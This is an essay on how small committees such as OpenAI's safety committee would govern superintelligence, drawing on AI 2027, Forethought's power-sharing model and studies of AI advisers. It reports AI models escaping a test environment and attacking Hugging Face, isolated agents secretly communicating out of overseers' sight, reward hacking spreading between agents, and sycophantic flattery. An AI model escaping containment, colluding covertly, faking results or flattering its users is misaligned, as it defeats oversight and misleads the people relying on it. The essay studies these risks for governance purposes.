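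*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a ten-member Oversight Committee set up jointly by the American government and the leading AI company. The president is a member. After researchers find signs that the company's most advanced AI is working against them, the committee votes on whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, two more members vote to slow down, which passes 6 to 4, and the committee ends up in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

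### How they compare with earlier ruling groups

OpenAI's board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. Even so, a committee member who remembers the episode may hesitate to confront a popular chief executive, even if the legal documents allow it.

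The Safety and Security Committee also depends on OpenAI for its information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes, and found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. All the committee's members are part-time. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy similarly got most of his facts about the operation from the officials who wanted it.

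Outside assessors could help with this. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would work inside the company to evaluate its models and safeguards. Such assessors would help the committee most if they reported to it directly.

Christiano's appointment may bring the committee some sincere disagreement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. But he wrote that the other members took the problem seriously, so they may agree with him more than an outsider would guess.

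Both companies face pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow development unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. If each company reasons this way, they face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone.

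The table applies the earlier evidence to these committees.

| Condition | Inference | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness of members | Members who disagree about a release before they meet will examine it more thoroughly | Strong, because experiments and appeals courts point the same way |
| Likeness of members | Hiring people from different careers will produce that disagreement | Weak, because people from different careers can share the same assumptions |
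| Clear feedback | Members will get better at judging releases with practice | Weak, because they never see what a blocked model would have done |
| A rival group | A committee will give in to competition more readily than a single chief executive would | Weak, because the gap between groups and individuals often shrinks when rivals meet repeatedly |
| Secrecy | Publishing members' remarks would reduce open disagreement | Strong, because this happened at the Federal Reserve after an unexpected change |
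| A dominant leader | A president or chief executive who states a preference first will narrow the discussion | Strong, because experimenters assigned leaders to behave this way |
| Answerability | Having to explain decisions to the attorneys general will make members more careful | Weak, because members can probably guess what the attorneys general want to hear |

The committee in *AI 2027* combines several of the worst conditions for group decisions. It meets in secret, it faces a rival in China, and its most powerful member can dismiss some of the others from their government jobs. Once it controls superintelligence, nobody outside is strong enough to hold it to account, whereas earlier ruling groups could lose a war or an election. This lack of accountability might make the members reckless, but the inference is weak because no group has ever been so secure. Much of the killing among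 French revolutionary leaders seems to have come from fear, and secure rulers might be less afraid.

### How many people should share the power?

A committee of ten could be too small even if it follows every sensible procedure. *The value of moral diversity*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how many people should share power if superintelligence lets them decide what happens to the universe's resources. Based on moral diversity alone, its estimate is about 10,000 to a million people, provided they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

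The first part of the model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use distant galaxies for whatever is morally best. "Rivals" want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life nearby and care little about what happens further away. The powerholders buy resources at auction, and because easygoers don't bid for distant galaxies, even one bodhisattva can buy a great many.

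If the powerholders include *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. Let *p* and *q* be the proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals in the population, and *N* the number of powerholders. If a future with neither type counts as zero, the expected fraction is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. The table gives the results when each type makes up one in 10,000 people.

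| Powerholders | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Adding powerholders helps at first because each one is another chance of finding a bodhisattva. Once there are enough people to expect one among them, adding more brings in rivals as fast as bodhisattvas, and the expected value levels off. Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's rough estimates range from one person in four to one in a million. Given that uncertainty, Forethought expects each tenfold increase in powerholders to help by a similar amount until there are roughly 100,000 to a million.

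A second argument gives a similar number. Suppose everyone cares mostly about a private project but also slightly about a shared one, such as relieving suffering. If each person values a unit spent on the shared project at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on their own, a deal in which all *N* people contribute benefits each of them once *mN* is at least 1. If *m* is one thousandth, the deal needs at least a thousand people. Forethought guesses that *m* could lie anywhere from one millionth to 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, a hundred powerholders could make the deal in only a third of cases, while a million could always make it.

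A third consideration favours a smaller group, which is less likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything or would threaten to do so to get their way. If one person in a million is such a "destroyer", a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63% chance. When Forethought adds destroyers to the first model, using its own guesses about how rare they are, adding powerholders improves the outcome up to about 10,000 people and worsens it beyond that. Forethought uses this figure as the bottom of its range. It gives destroyers less weight than the other arguments because it thinks a single person probably could not do so much damage.

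Powerholders may also improve one another's values by arguing about them, and this needs far fewer people. A lone ruler can surround himself with people who depend on him and never contradict him. Forethought therefore expects most of the gain to come from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100, or from one like-minded group to several. This is a guess, but its direction is consistent with experiments in this area, in which even groups of three did much better when their members disagreed. Forethought thinks extra people could keep adding rare moral insights until there are about 10,000 powerholders, by which point someone would probably have told his AI to search every known value system for such insights.

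Forethought admits that real powerholders would be much more alike than those in its model, especially if a small group had seized power together. If a thousand powerholders came from 20 circles, and everyone in a circle had the same values, they should count as only 20 people in the first model. The expected share would then fall from 9% to 0.2%. Employees of one AI laboratory, or officials of one administration, could easily be that similar.

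The model also assumes that each powerholder controls resources he can trade. On a committee of ten with one vote per member, a lone bodhisattva who loses every vote 9 to 1 may get nothing for his distant galaxies. Adding members to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust would therefore not bring the benefits Forethought describes unless the rules gave minorities something to bargain with.

Forethought thinks the best number of people is probably higher than its range, since the calculation leaves out fairness and the tendency of coups to produce bad rulers. But all its figures depend on guesses about how common certain kinds of people are, so the exact range deserves little confidence. Its argument that a handful of similar people is too few is more robust.

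### The case against spreading control widely

One worry about giving many people access to superintelligence, rather than a small committee, is that somebody would then have the means to kill everyone else. Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology makes mass destruction easy enough, a civilisation with many independent actors will eventually contain one who uses it. AI could be an especially bad case, because someone with a capable system might use it to design new weapons or to build a still more capable system before anyone could respond.

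Defenders would have AI too, and usually more of it. A police force might stop armed drones, and a laboratory might quickly find a vaccine for an engineered virus. But defenders would need a defence against every weapon anyone could invent, and one failure might be enough to cause a disaster. Watching everybody closely enough to prevent attacks would itself concentrate power in whoever ran the surveillance.

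Whether many or few people should control powerful AI therefore depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which nobody knows. Forethought doubts that one person could destroy civilisation, which in effect assumes that defence has the advantage. Someone who thinks one person probably could should prefer far fewer powerholders than the range Forethought gives.

A small committee could be safer than a single ruler, depending on how it commands the AI. Suppose 5% of the people likely to gain such power are cruel enough to cause a disaster. A single ruler would have a 5% chance of being one of them. If five independently chosen people decide by majority, the chance that cruel members control the committee is only 0.1%. But if the AI obeys any one of the five, the chance that a cruel member can command it rises to 23%. Majority rule helps only if the system enforces it and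 the members did not reach the committee through the same ruthless struggle.

Defenders of concentrated power also argue that a perfectly secure ruler would become kinder because he would have no rivals to fear. This is possible, but no ruler has ever been perfectly secure, so it is a guess about psychology. Historical rulers were often cruellest to people who could not threaten or bargain with them. A ruler with superintelligence would not need anybody's labour, and he could surround himself with machines that agreed with him.

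### AI advisers that confer first

Committees will probably ask AI systems for advice long before they control superintelligence. Several systems may discuss a question and give the committee a joint answer, in which case the systems will have made a group decision before any human speaks. Experiments on groups of language models suggest that their discussions have some of the same faults as human ones.

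Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared 214 national-security experts, playing in teams, with language models simulating such teams in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive. They also changed depending on whether the researchers asked for a decision directly or first had the model simulate a discussion among the players. These discussions had a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or that they were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a simulated debate as a real one.

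A test in September 2026 found that groups of models did not become more extreme by default. Persuasive arguments theory would predict this for copies of one model, because they already know the same arguments. A committee could change that by giving each AI adviser different documents or instructions.

Discussion seems to shift models' answers to moral questions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Anita Keshmirian and colleagues had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help several others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. Groups of people shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. People in groups pay more attention to consequences, whereas the models gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial. A committee that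 had three AI advisers discuss a strike likely to kill civilians might therefore get a more permissive answer than if it had asked one.

AI models can also lose information when they talk to each other. In tests from June 2026, discussion erased 72% of the key facts in the worst case, though losses were typically smaller. This suggests that a committee should read both the agreed summary and what each AI adviser thought before the discussion. Sharing can also narrow advisers' choices for no good reason, as it did when GPT-4o agents settled on one of several equally good groups of job candidates.

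Bad behaviour can spread between agents too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work gave little protection, and the agents went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents were completing tasks, not advising rulers, but an adviser that learns to fake test results could also learn to fake risk assessments.

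Keeping AI advisers apart may be difficult. Before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents had been using an improvised message board since May, and that OpenAI staff who noticed it did not understand its significance at the time. A committee that consulted ten separate systems could believe it was getting ten independent opinions when the systems had already agreed on one.

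### Advisers that flatter

Language models tend to tell people what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, participants either discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model or read a model's reply to an imaginary conflict. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly.

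An AI assistant that praises its user's reasoning could do more damage in a small committee than to one person. Suppose three members read the same report, and each is rightly 60% confident that a model is safe to release. Each asks his own assistant, which praises his reasoning, and his confidence rises to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. At the meeting they treat one another's confidence as independent evidence. Multiplying the three odds together gives 27 to 1, so they conclude that they can be 96% sure, although they all relied on the same report, which justifies only 60%.

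If the members disagree at the start, flattery could instead deepen their disagreement. Each would arrive with better arguments for his own side and more certainty that the others were wrong, and the committee might fail to decide. Forethought makes the related point that reflection improves only if powerholders argue with one another rather than retreat to AIs that flatter them.

These effects on committees are conjecture. Cheng and colleagues tested individuals with personal quarrels, not officials who share responsibility, and a committee might notice that every member's assistant had agreed with him. Flattery might even help a member who is reluctant to voice his doubts. George Ball kept objecting to the war in Vietnam without such encouragement, but Schlesinger kept quiet in the meetings before the Bay of Pigs, and an assistant that praised his doubts might have persuaded him to speak.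 A model instructed to criticise every plan would be a more dependable source of objections, provided the members do not learn to ignore it as they might ignore a human devil's advocate.
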